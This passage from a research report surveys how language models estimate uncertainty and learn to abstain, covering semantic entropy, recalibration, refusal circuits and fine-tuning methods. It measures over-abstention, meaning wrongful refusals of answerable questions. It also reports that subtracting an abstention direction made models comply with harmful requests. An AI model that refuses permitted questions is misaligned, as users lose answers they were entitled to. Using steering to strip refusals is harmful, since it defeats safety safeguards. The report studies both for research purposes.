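Probes need labelled answers and access to the model's activations, and they often do worse on tasks unlike those they were trained on. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant, semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024. These probes are meant to keep most of the benefit of semantic entropy with less computation than repeated sampling.

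### From a raw score to a probability

The threshold t is a probability, but many of these scores are not. An entropy of 0.90 nats or a mean log-probability of −0.46 can't be compared with t = 0.75 until labelled answers show how often answers with such scores are right.

Logistic recalibration fits an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score)),

choosing a and b so that the curve best predicts which labelled answers were correct. With semantic entropy as the score, the fit might give a = 2 and b = −2.5. Complete agreement would then correspond to a probability of 0.88, and the birthday example to 0.44. A nine-to-one split gives 0.77 and an eight-to-two split 0.68, so at t = 0.75 the model should answer only if at least nine of the ten samples agree.

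Isotonic recalibration fits the closest curve that never falls as confidence rises, whether or not that curve is S-shaped. If three equally large groups, in order of rising confidence, are right 50%, 70% and 60% of the time, it assigns 50% to the first and merges the other two at 65%. Because it is more flexible, it needs more labelled answers than the logistic curve, which has only two numbers to estimate.

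Scores that already lie between 0 and 1 may need the same treatment. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash had an average P(True) of 0.78, but 91% of its answers were correct. Applying a threshold of 0.8 directly to these scores would have meant withholding a typical answer.

An uncertainty measure can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, and found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on one benchmark but a calibration error of about 45 percentage points.

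Recalibration also depends on accurate labels, because a right answer marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence. Automatic marking in the study by Meyer and colleagues rejected several right answers, such as "Hazell" where the key said "James Hazell". Correcting such cases and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%.

With few labelled answers, a cut-off can also look safe by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, therefore choose the cut-off using an upper bound on the error rate. If 25 of 500 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the simpler of their two bounds is 10.5% at 95% confidence. If the developer compares 20 candidate cut-offs, that bound rises to 12.7%. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, this one holds only if future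 questions resemble the labelled ones.

### How well the signals rank answers

Farquhar and colleagues compared the signals in 2024 and found that semantic entropy performed best, with an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. The averages for the other signals were 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final activations. They also noted that P(True) improved with model size and might become more competitive.

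Two comparisons from 2026 fit that expectation. The table's figures for Llama-3.2-1B come from *The Origins of Stochasticity*, and the others come from Meyer and colleagues.

| Model | Repeated samples | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

For the tiny model, repeated sampling was the only one of the three signals that worked well. The two larger models rated their own answers so accurately that sampling was the weakest signal. But DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Sonnet 5 only eight, so one additional confident error could change the figures noticeably. Meyer and colleagues also used only three extra samples, which allow four levels of agreement and produce many ties. The results may also not hold for harder questions, since they come from a trivia test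 on which the models are over 90% accurate.

Other recent results are less favourable to asking the model how confident it is. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation* tested 12 models that take images as well as text. On long open-ended answers, sampling methods ranked best, and the models' stated confidence performed near chance.

Semantic entropy's performance varies widely. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.81 for three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the test included other sources of uncertainty, the range fell to 0.71 to 0.79. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.62 for the commercial model GPT-5.4 on seven small datasets.

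Pawar and colleagues got better results from TopK, a score that combines the uncertainty of individual tokens with how much confidence varies across the samples. Its results ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 on the same datasets. On every dataset, though, the best method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method. These comparisons don't support a general ranking, so a developer has to test the signals on the model and questions at hand.

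### How post-training changes the signals

Post-training can change what a confidence score means, even if the score comes from the same formula. Kadavath and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies that people prefer, left their models badly calibrated. Raising the temperature setting to 2.5, which flattens the model's probabilities, largely fixed this on three tests. In a choice between two options, a probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.86.

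*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Llama 2, an older open model. The RLHF versions were more confident and gave less varied answers, but their uncertainty still ranked answers well. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose after RLHF from 0.78 to 0.85 for semantic entropy and from 0.61 to 0.80 for the answer's total log-probability.

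Training for mathematical reasoning can disturb the ranking too. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of problems. The first used supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a stronger model. The second used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model generates its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

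One study measured a model's confidence by how strongly its probabilities concentrate on one next token. It tested whether this score, taken before the model wrote any reasoning, predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote over many attempts. It also used the score after the reasoning, keeping the 10% of attempts with the highest average confidence and taking the majority vote among only those. The table gives averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

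| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to be more confident at the start of problems it would fail than at the start of those it would solve, giving an AUROC of 0.320. The score is still informative, since reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.680. Logistic recalibration could find the reversal because its slope, b, can be negative, but an isotonic fit that assumed the original direction would not. After the reasoning, the same model's confidence did identify its better attempts.

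The distilled model showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its confidence early in the reasoning helped distinguish right attempts from wrong ones, but late in the reasoning it was more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones. A confidence cut-off that worked before post-training, or at another point in the answer, can therefore fail. The experiment covers only mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model, so other models may change differently.

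Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make token entropy a weaker measure of uncertainty. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found that small models became more confident on datasets they had trained on, and that token entropy then predicted their errors poorly. They instead ask each multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" as an option the second time, and have the model abstain if its answer changes.

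Averaged over four models without this extra training, the method cut wrong answers from 40% to 20% of all questions, but also withheld right answers to about 9%. The models rarely chose "I don't know" and mostly switched from one wrong option to another. After fine-tuning, the method still reduced the combined total of wrong answers and withheld right ones by 8 percentage points, while entropy thresholds reduced it by at most about 2.5.

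Post-training can improve an uncertainty signal when it is designed to do so. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, fine-tuning for calibration raised the AUROC of the digit-based score from 0.84 to 0.88 on questions like those in the training data.

### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong answer that the uncertainty signal marks as high confidence. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They say it doesn't cover errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

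Sampling more answers doesn't help detect errors that a model makes with high probability. If training has led a model to give a wrong date with a probability of 0.98, ten samples will all agree about 82% of the time, in which case their entropy is 0. A correct date with the same probability would produce the same agreement and equally high token probabilities, so neither entropy nor token probability can distinguish the two answers.

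Errors that a model repeats across samples limit how far a threshold on agreement can reduce selective risk. If a model's ten samples agree completely on 70 questions and it gets 7 of them wrong, no threshold can bring its selective risk below 10%. With a penalty of k = 9 for each wrong answer, those 70 answers score 63 − 7 × 9 = 0, no better than abstaining on all of them.

In the small study by Meyer and colleagues, a model's samples often agreed on a wrong answer. All three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Sonnet 5's eight. Pawar and colleagues found that all the samples fell into one group for 39% of the wrong answers on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and for 99% on a set of financial summaries.

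The 99% probably overstates how often the model repeated the same error. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by how similar their texts were overall rather than by whether each implied the other, so two summaries that differed in one figure could be grouped together. A version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on these summaries from 0.49 to 0.75.

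Some confident errors concern facts that the model can state correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that three small open models consistently answered correctly, then changed the surrounding prompt. The models then got 3% to 14% of them wrong. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate. Using token probabilities and semantic entropy, Simhi and colleagues classed 9% to 43% of such errors as certain. Sampling again with the same prompt would not reveal these certain errors, though rewording the prompt might.

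Combining signals catches some of the errors that agreement between samples misses. Pawar and colleagues found that when all the samples fell into one group, the median TopK uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these wrong answers had lower TopK uncertainty than the median right answer. A classifier trained on both token and meaning signals performed best in nearly half of their comparisons across four models.

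A model's activations also contain information about its uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe of the activations to choose among them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question where the model had no preference for the right answer. The method can't help when none of the sampled answers is right.

Errors that the model repeated consistently were also harder to detect from its activations. Probes detected them with AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers. Probes that Simhi and colleagues trained specifically on confident errors outperformed general methods by 1% to 5%.

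Meyer and colleagues recommend using a model's confidence to decide which answers to check against an outside source. This would catch many doubtful answers, but a system that checks only those would miss errors the model is confident in.

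## Why internal doubt often fails to stop an answer

A probe can often detect doubt in a language model's activations, yet the model answers anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of open models to find out why. In their account, a tendency to answer builds up through the earlier layers, and the signals against answering come late and are often too weak to reverse it.

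### The commit-abstain margin

The commit-abstain margin compares logits, the raw scores behind a model's token probabilities, just before the model writes its first token. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear", "Cannot" and the "I" of "I don't know". They treated every other token as the possible start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is then

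Δ(x) = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token.

If "15" has a logit of 12.0 and "I" has 10.5, the margin is +1.5, so "15" is about 4.5 times as probable as "I". The model leans towards answering when the margin is positive and towards abstaining when it is negative.

The margin was measured in ten open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows, such as future events. Others come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or lack one of the documents needed to answer them.

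The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply in 97.6% of cases. Most exceptions were replies that began like an answer and then changed course. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well (mean AUROC 0.811, range 0.640 to 0.913). But an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin on the answering side, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

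The opposite error was just as common. On average, the ten models' margins favoured abstaining on about 29% of the answerable questions. For the Qwen model with the fewest unsupported answers, the figure was 45%. The margins for answerable and unanswerable questions overlapped, so no cut-off could have separated them cleanly, and a general bias towards answering doesn't fully explain the models' errors.

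These findings concern questions without a supported answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a question about a birthday that the model never learned. Some of the labels are also debatable. One question labeled "unanswerable" asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B said yes, which counts as an error under the answer key, though many readers would accept it.

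### How the margin builds up through the layers

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP block, which transforms the information held at each word. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. The margin is therefore a sum with one term per component:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ vₖ(x),

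where vₖ(x) is the amount that component k adds to the margin and κ(x) covers the few terms that belong to no component. The split treats a final rescaling step as fixed. For the question about multiple sclerosis, the margin was +7.94. A single MLP block in layer 19 contributed +8.27, so everything else added up to −0.33, slightly on the abstaining side.

A large contribution doesn't prove that a component matters to the decision, since it may be equally large for every question. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with gates:

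1. They attached a gate to each of 72 to 87 promising components per model. The gate multiplies the component's output by a number between 0 and 1, and the model itself stays unchanged.
2. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. From that point they continued the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate.

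A component is called commitment-promoting if its gate stays open despite pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed despite pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure both times, the component makes little difference. The components that mattered made up a median of 5.2% of each model, and their contributions alone gave the correct sign of the margin in 88% of cases.

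Nguyen and colleagues also tracked the running total from layer to layer. On unanswerable questions, it moved towards answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When the model abstained, the total then fell sharply. When it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too late to drop below zero.

The names of the two component types can mislead, because the gates respond to the difference between a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, not to which way it pushes. In an example from the paper, a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, although it pushes towards answering both times. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would count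 as commitment-promoting, even though a good doubt signal would behave this way.

This may explain the odd result that removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The removal also cut the AUROC by 0.17 on average. So the layer-by-layer totals are better evidence for a late correction than the counts of each component type, though they only describe the process and don't test its cause.

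### A small policy that reads the contributions

Nguyen and colleagues next trained a small neural network that uses the selected components' contributions to predict whether a question is answerable. The network predicts this before the model writes anything, and the system abstains if the predicted probability is too low. The table gives averages over ten models and three datasets.

| Method | AUROC | Correct decisions |
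|---|---|---|
| Abstain if the margin is below zero | 0.782 | 69.2% |
| Small network on randomly chosen components | 0.757 | 69.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.529 | 54.9% |
| HaMI, a detector that reads full activations | 0.838 | 79.2% |
| Small network on the selected components | 0.864 | 81.4% |

The gain over the model's own margin was 12.2 percentage points. A better cut-off can't account for all of it, because the AUROC rose too. The individual contributions must therefore contain information that disappears when the model adds them up. Logistic regression on the same contributions gained 10.6 points, so most of that information is easy to extract.

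But the policy mainly reduced wrongful abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Since half the questions were answerable, the accuracy figures imply that unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to about 25% of unanswerable questions.

Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, was hardly better than guessing here. One likely reason is that it is as low when all ten samples abstain as when all ten give the same date.

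### Familiar names and missing facts

Research on how models recognise names comes closer to the case of an unknown birthday. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found a circuit that makes the model decline by default. Features (patterns in the activations that tend to respond to one kind of thing) that respond to familiar names suppress this circuit, so the model answers. When they suppress it when they shouldn't, the model makes up an answer. Lindsey and colleagues could produce both refusals and fabrications by intervening on the circuit.

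Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found similar features in Gemma 2, an open model, in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names responded to the invented film "20 Angry Men" but not to the real film "12 Angry Men".

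Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter version decline nearly every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often than normal. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but could make the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The added signal was about twice as large as the model's normal activations, so removing the direction is better evidence of what the model ordinarily relies on.

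A model can recognise a person's name without having learned a particular fact about them. For example, its training data may mention a computer scientist often but never give their birthday. If recognising the name turns off the default refusal, the model will supply a date anyway. This would explain some wrong answers to answerable questions, a case the commit-abstain study left out.

In one account, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default unless familiarity overrides this, while in the other, the ten open models start out leaning towards answering. Both may be right, since the studies used different models and kinds of question. In both accounts, the wrong answer appears when the signal for abstaining is too weak at the end.

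### Whether confidence causes abstention

Even when a model's doubt can be measured, it may not affect whether the model answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each and recorded the recalibrated probability of the option it chose. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

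Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second round much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. Ten extra percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence. It answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second round, it abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. The same confidence score had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If the score had worked as well here, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have produced far fewer errors. The prompt may have increased abstentions because it included an incorrect warning that some questions might have no right option.

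Kumaran and colleagues ran a causal test on Gemma 3 27B, because they could edit its activations. They took the model's average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence ones. They then used a technique called activation steering, adding this vector to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model worked on 500 other questions. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the 500 questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

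In a statistical breakdown, Kumaran and colleagues attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. These shares are less informative than they look because high confidence was defined as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining, so the vector partly encodes the choice to abstain. The experiment shows that an internal state related to confidence can drive abstention, but not that this state is purely an estimate of whether the answer is right.

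Gemma's activations just before the answer were a poor predictor of correctness, with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers controlled for two measures of confidence, any remaining information about correctness in the activations did not help predict abstention. A model that abstains based on its confidence will still give wrong answers when it is confident in them.

### "I don't know" and safety refusals

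Training a model to say "I don't know" could also change how it handles harmful requests, if both kinds of refusal depend on the same activations. To study this, researchers compute a direction for each kind by taking the average activations for prompts that call for a refusal and subtracting the average for similar prompts that don't. They then compare the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

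Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a large overlap between the two kinds of refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts with matching topics and wording. In each set, one prompt asks about something the model can't know, one asks for something unsafe or private, and the other two are answerable versions. Across six models, the similarity between the two kinds of refusal peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, usually in the first half of the layers. Differences appeared mainly near the end, where words such as "legal" and "privacy" became more likely for the safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. They kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the result may not hold for borderline cases.

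Two other studies found less overlap. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction common to three kinds of unanswerable question. Its similarity to the safety direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across models. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) measured a similarity of only 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and safety in Qwen3-4B. This is small but probably not due to chance, because two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Because the three studies used different prompts, models and layers, and Son and colleagues reported the peak similarity, the safest reading is that the directions partially overlap.

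Steering experiments support a link between abstaining when unsure and refusing harmful requests. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model at first replied that it couldn't recall such a character. When they subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Lim and colleagues found that subtracting the abstention direction made models comply with harmful requests they normally refuse.

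Adding an abstention direction makes a model decline to answer without making it better informed. Lim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. With the direction added, the model replied that there was no record of such a person, although the answer is Cleopatra. When the direction was added to Qwen 3.5, 60% of replies contained both abstention language and an attempted answer, and only 28% were full abstentions.

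A model can even answer "I don't know" because of a role it is playing. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude Haiku 3.5 replied that it didn't know the square root of 27 when it was instructed to act as a preschool student. It answered correctly without those instructions.

### Implications for training

Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that whether a model answers is largely determined before it writes any caveat. Training that only adds words of doubt may therefore not change whether it answers, which would fit the coding models that hedge but still comply. This is an inference, because none of these studies trained a model to hedge and then measured its margin. The margin is also an imperfect measure of whether a model will answer, since "I" can begin both "I believe it is 15 June" and "I don't know".

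The timing may differ in models that reason at length before they answer. Itai and colleagues added their direction for ambiguous questions to Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. Its reasoning then mentioned the ambiguity, and it replied with a request for clarification instead of the wrong answer it had given before. Training such models could target the reasoning as well as the first word of the reply.

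Fine-tuning probably doesn't have to create the signal of doubt. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base version of Gemma 2, before any fine-tuning, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

Because knowledge refusals overlap with safety refusals, the order of training matters. When Son and colleagues trained models on safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second, general ability and the number of correct answers fell substantially. Training in the opposite order preserved both.

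Making a model more likely to abstain in general is not enough to reduce its errors. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components that promote abstention, the model gave unsupported answers to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but wrongly abstained on 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. The overall error rate stayed at about 31%. To lower it, training has to teach the model which questions to answer and which to abstain on, which requires examples sorted by what that particular model knows.

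## Fine-tuning on the model's own uncertain questions

Before any fine-tuning, a developer can ask a model the training questions to find out which ones it should abstain on. The questions it answers badly become examples of when to say "I don't know".

### The recipe

1. Put every training question to the model, once or several times, and record its answers.
2. Give each question a confidence score, such as the share of its answers that are right or one of the uncertainty signals described above.
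3. Choose a cut. If a question scores below it, make "I don't know" the target reply. Otherwise keep an answer as the target, either the model's own or the one in the answer key.
4. Fine-tune the model to make each target reply more probable.

Suppose a model is asked two questions ten times each. It answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" every time. For "When is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?", it mostly answers "15 June" and is wrong all ten times. Its accuracy is 1.0 on the first question and 0 on the second. The mean log-probability might be −0.03 for "Canberra", compared with the −0.46 calculated earlier for "15 June". A threshold of 0.5 on accuracy or −0.3 on mean log-probability gives the same training targets, "Canberra" for the first question and "I don't know" for the second.

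Training on the birthday question makes "I" more likely as the first word of the reply and "15" less likely. That example alone would teach the model little beyond how to reply about Kalai. With thousands of such pairs, the model can learn something that the "I don't know" questions have in common. Ideally that is its internal signal of doubt, but it could also be a cruder pattern, such as being about obscure people.

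The choice of cutoff matters most for questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. If it gets a question right seven times out of ten, a cutoff of 0.5 keeps the answer and a cutoff of 0.75 replaces it.

### Sorting by correctness

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later methods are usually compared with. A model answers each training question once, and its answer is compared with the answer key. In the main version, the model is then trained to give the correct answer and add "I am sure" if its original answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong, so it learns to add a caveat rather than abstain. Later papers generally use the name R-Tuning for a variant in which the expression of uncertainty replaces the answer.

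Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. LLaMA-13B's average precision on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, was 69% with R-Tuning and 52% with ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were under one point for two smaller models on the same test, and for all three models on a test of simple facts.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. They trained Llama 2 chat models on TriviaQA and tested them on 11,313 further questions. The table gives percentages of all test questions. In the last two rows, the 7-billion-parameter model learned from labels that described what a different model knew.

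| Model and source of labels | Right | Wrong | Abstained, unknown | Abstained, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, its own | 28.6 | 6.0 | 46.2 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, its own | 57.8 | 8.7 | 22.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, from Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 3.3 | 50.7 | 27.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, from Baichuan2 7B | 8.9 | 1.7 | 53.1 | 36.4 |

Fine-tuned on its own labels, the 7B model answered 35% of the questions and got 17% of those answers wrong. It would score about +11 per 100 questions at a penalty of k = 3, but −25 at k = 9. The labels required ten right answers out of ten, but the trained model still makes too many errors for a threshold of 0.9, so the cutoff in the training labels is not the threshold t that the model applies.

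*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of turning ten sampled answers into training targets for Llama 2 13B. The simplest method kept an answer if at least one of the ten samples was right. The model trained this way abstained on 48% of the questions that neither it nor the original model got right, and on 10% of those that the original got right.

Another version, Multisample, puts all ten samples into the training set and replaces only the wrong ones with "I don't know". A question with nine right answers and one wrong one therefore appears nine times with an answer and once with "I don't know". This raised the two abstention rates to 68% and 16%. A model that fitted these targets perfectly would give "I don't know" a probability equal to its own error rate. If it always chose the most probable reply, and right answers all had the same wording,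 it would abstain when it was wrong more than half the time. Multisample therefore has an implicit threshold of about 0.5.

### Sorting by uncertainty

Correctness labels require an answer key, so some versions sort the questions by an uncertainty signal instead. In R-Tuning-U, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, calculated the entropy over the distinct answers and labelled the most uncertain half of the questions "unsure". On MMLU, this raised average precision from 59% to 65% for LLaMA-7B but lowered it from 69% to 66% for LLaMA-13B. The half split is also arbitrary, because a model that could correctly answer 90% of the questions would still learn to label half of them "unsure".

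Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, sorted the questions by semantic entropy instead. They trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 questions from each of several datasets. If the model answers I of D questions wrongly and C correctly, their measure of performance is

AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)],

where lower is better. For sentence-length answers on familiar types of question, semantic entropy gave 0.364, R-Tuning 0.399 and R-Tuning-U 0.521. The untrained model scored 0.380, so only semantic entropy improved on it.

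This measure puts abstention at a disadvantage. In the 100-question example from the first section, answering everything gives an AED of 0.45, and answering only the 40 most confident questions gives 0.47. Lower is better, so answering everything ranks first, although the selective policy scores higher even at k = 1, by 28 points to 10. R-Tuning's poor result here therefore doesn't show that it would also do poorly under a penalty for errors.

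Another approach leaves out questions that are hard to classify. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, argue that correctness labels are noisy near the boundary of a model's knowledge, where a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a badly formatted answer counts as ignorance. They trained a probe on 10,000 questions that the model had got right or wrong, applied it to new questions and kept the 25% on which the probe was most certain. Training the probe still requires an answer key.

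Qwen3-8B's score on TriviaQA, which combines answering known questions with abstaining on unknown ones, rose from 75.0 with R-Tuning to 77.6. Keeping only the questions on which ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong achieved nearly half of that gain, with a score of 76.2. Training on the quarter of questions that the probe was least certain about gave 73.2.

### Mean log-probability as the only supervision

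In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) fine-tuned models without an answer key. Each model answered every training question once, and the question's score was the mean log-probability of that answer. The training target was "I'm not sure" for the lowest-scoring questions and the model's own answer, right or wrong, for the rest. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

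The experiments covered six open models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The 700 development questions and 700 test questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many little-known people and works. No person, place or work appeared in both the development and test sets. Gemma 2 27B was chosen to judge the answers because it belongs to neither of the model families tested.

For comparison, Asaria and colleagues trained each model the same way but with correctness labels, replacing the answers the original model got wrong. They then set the label-free version's cutoff so that both versions had roughly the same coverage. The table shows the percentage of answers that were wrong, with the label-free version's coverage in the last column.

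| Model | Original | With labels | Without labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19 |

Abstaining at random would have left these error rates unchanged, so both kinds of training taught the models something about which questions to answer. At k = 3, all but the two smallest of the six label-free models beat the always-abstain baseline. At k = 9, none do, because every model gets more than 10% of its answers wrong.

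The 95% confidence intervals for the two methods overlapped on all six models. Asaria and colleagues describe this as a failure to detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the methods are equally good. At 38% coverage, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 266 test questions and got about 44 wrong. With labels, it would have got about 40 wrong at the same coverage.

Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the difference, from 5 percentage points in favor of the label-free method to 8 points against it. For Qwen3-1.7B, which answered only about 56 questions, the uncertainty is about 17 points either way.

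To show that the methods are practically equal, a researcher would choose the largest difference that doesn't matter, such as 3 points, and the whole interval would have to lie within that distance of zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, this would take roughly 1,100 answers from each method, even if their observed error rates were identical. Each method had only one training run per model, so the intervals leave out variation between runs. The label-free version had lower error rates on five of the six models, but Asaria and colleagues say the small remaining differences in coverage tend to favour it.

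It is still plausible that labels add little here. Neither version has an answer key at test time, so both must rely on the question and the model's internal state. Labels have one advantage in principle, since they replace confident errors with "I don't know", while the label-free method trains the model to repeat them. But Orgad and colleagues found that confident errors are hard to recognise from a model's activations, so what a model learns from those extra labels may not help much on new questions.

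Asaria and colleagues also trained a version that gave the low-confidence questions extra weight instead of replacing their answers. It answered almost every question and made as many errors as the original model. This suggests that the improvement comes from abstaining rather than from extra training on hard questions, although the control used only 250 questions and simple string matching.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a similar contrast in four open models. They selected the 2.5% of training examples that seemed to influence abstention most. Rewriting the replies in those examples as abstentions made the models abstain more on unanswerable questions. Doubling the weight of selected examples without changing their replies had no consistent effect.

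The main weakness of the label-free method is that it misses confident errors. Asaria and colleagues report that the model answered 36% of all test items wrongly with confidence too high for the signal to flag. That figure can't describe the runs in the table, where wrong answers make up at most about 7% of all questions. It must come from a setting with much higher coverage, which the paper doesn't identify. The figure still suggests that a developer who wants the model to answer most questions will leave most of its errors in place.

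### Over-abstention and general difficulty

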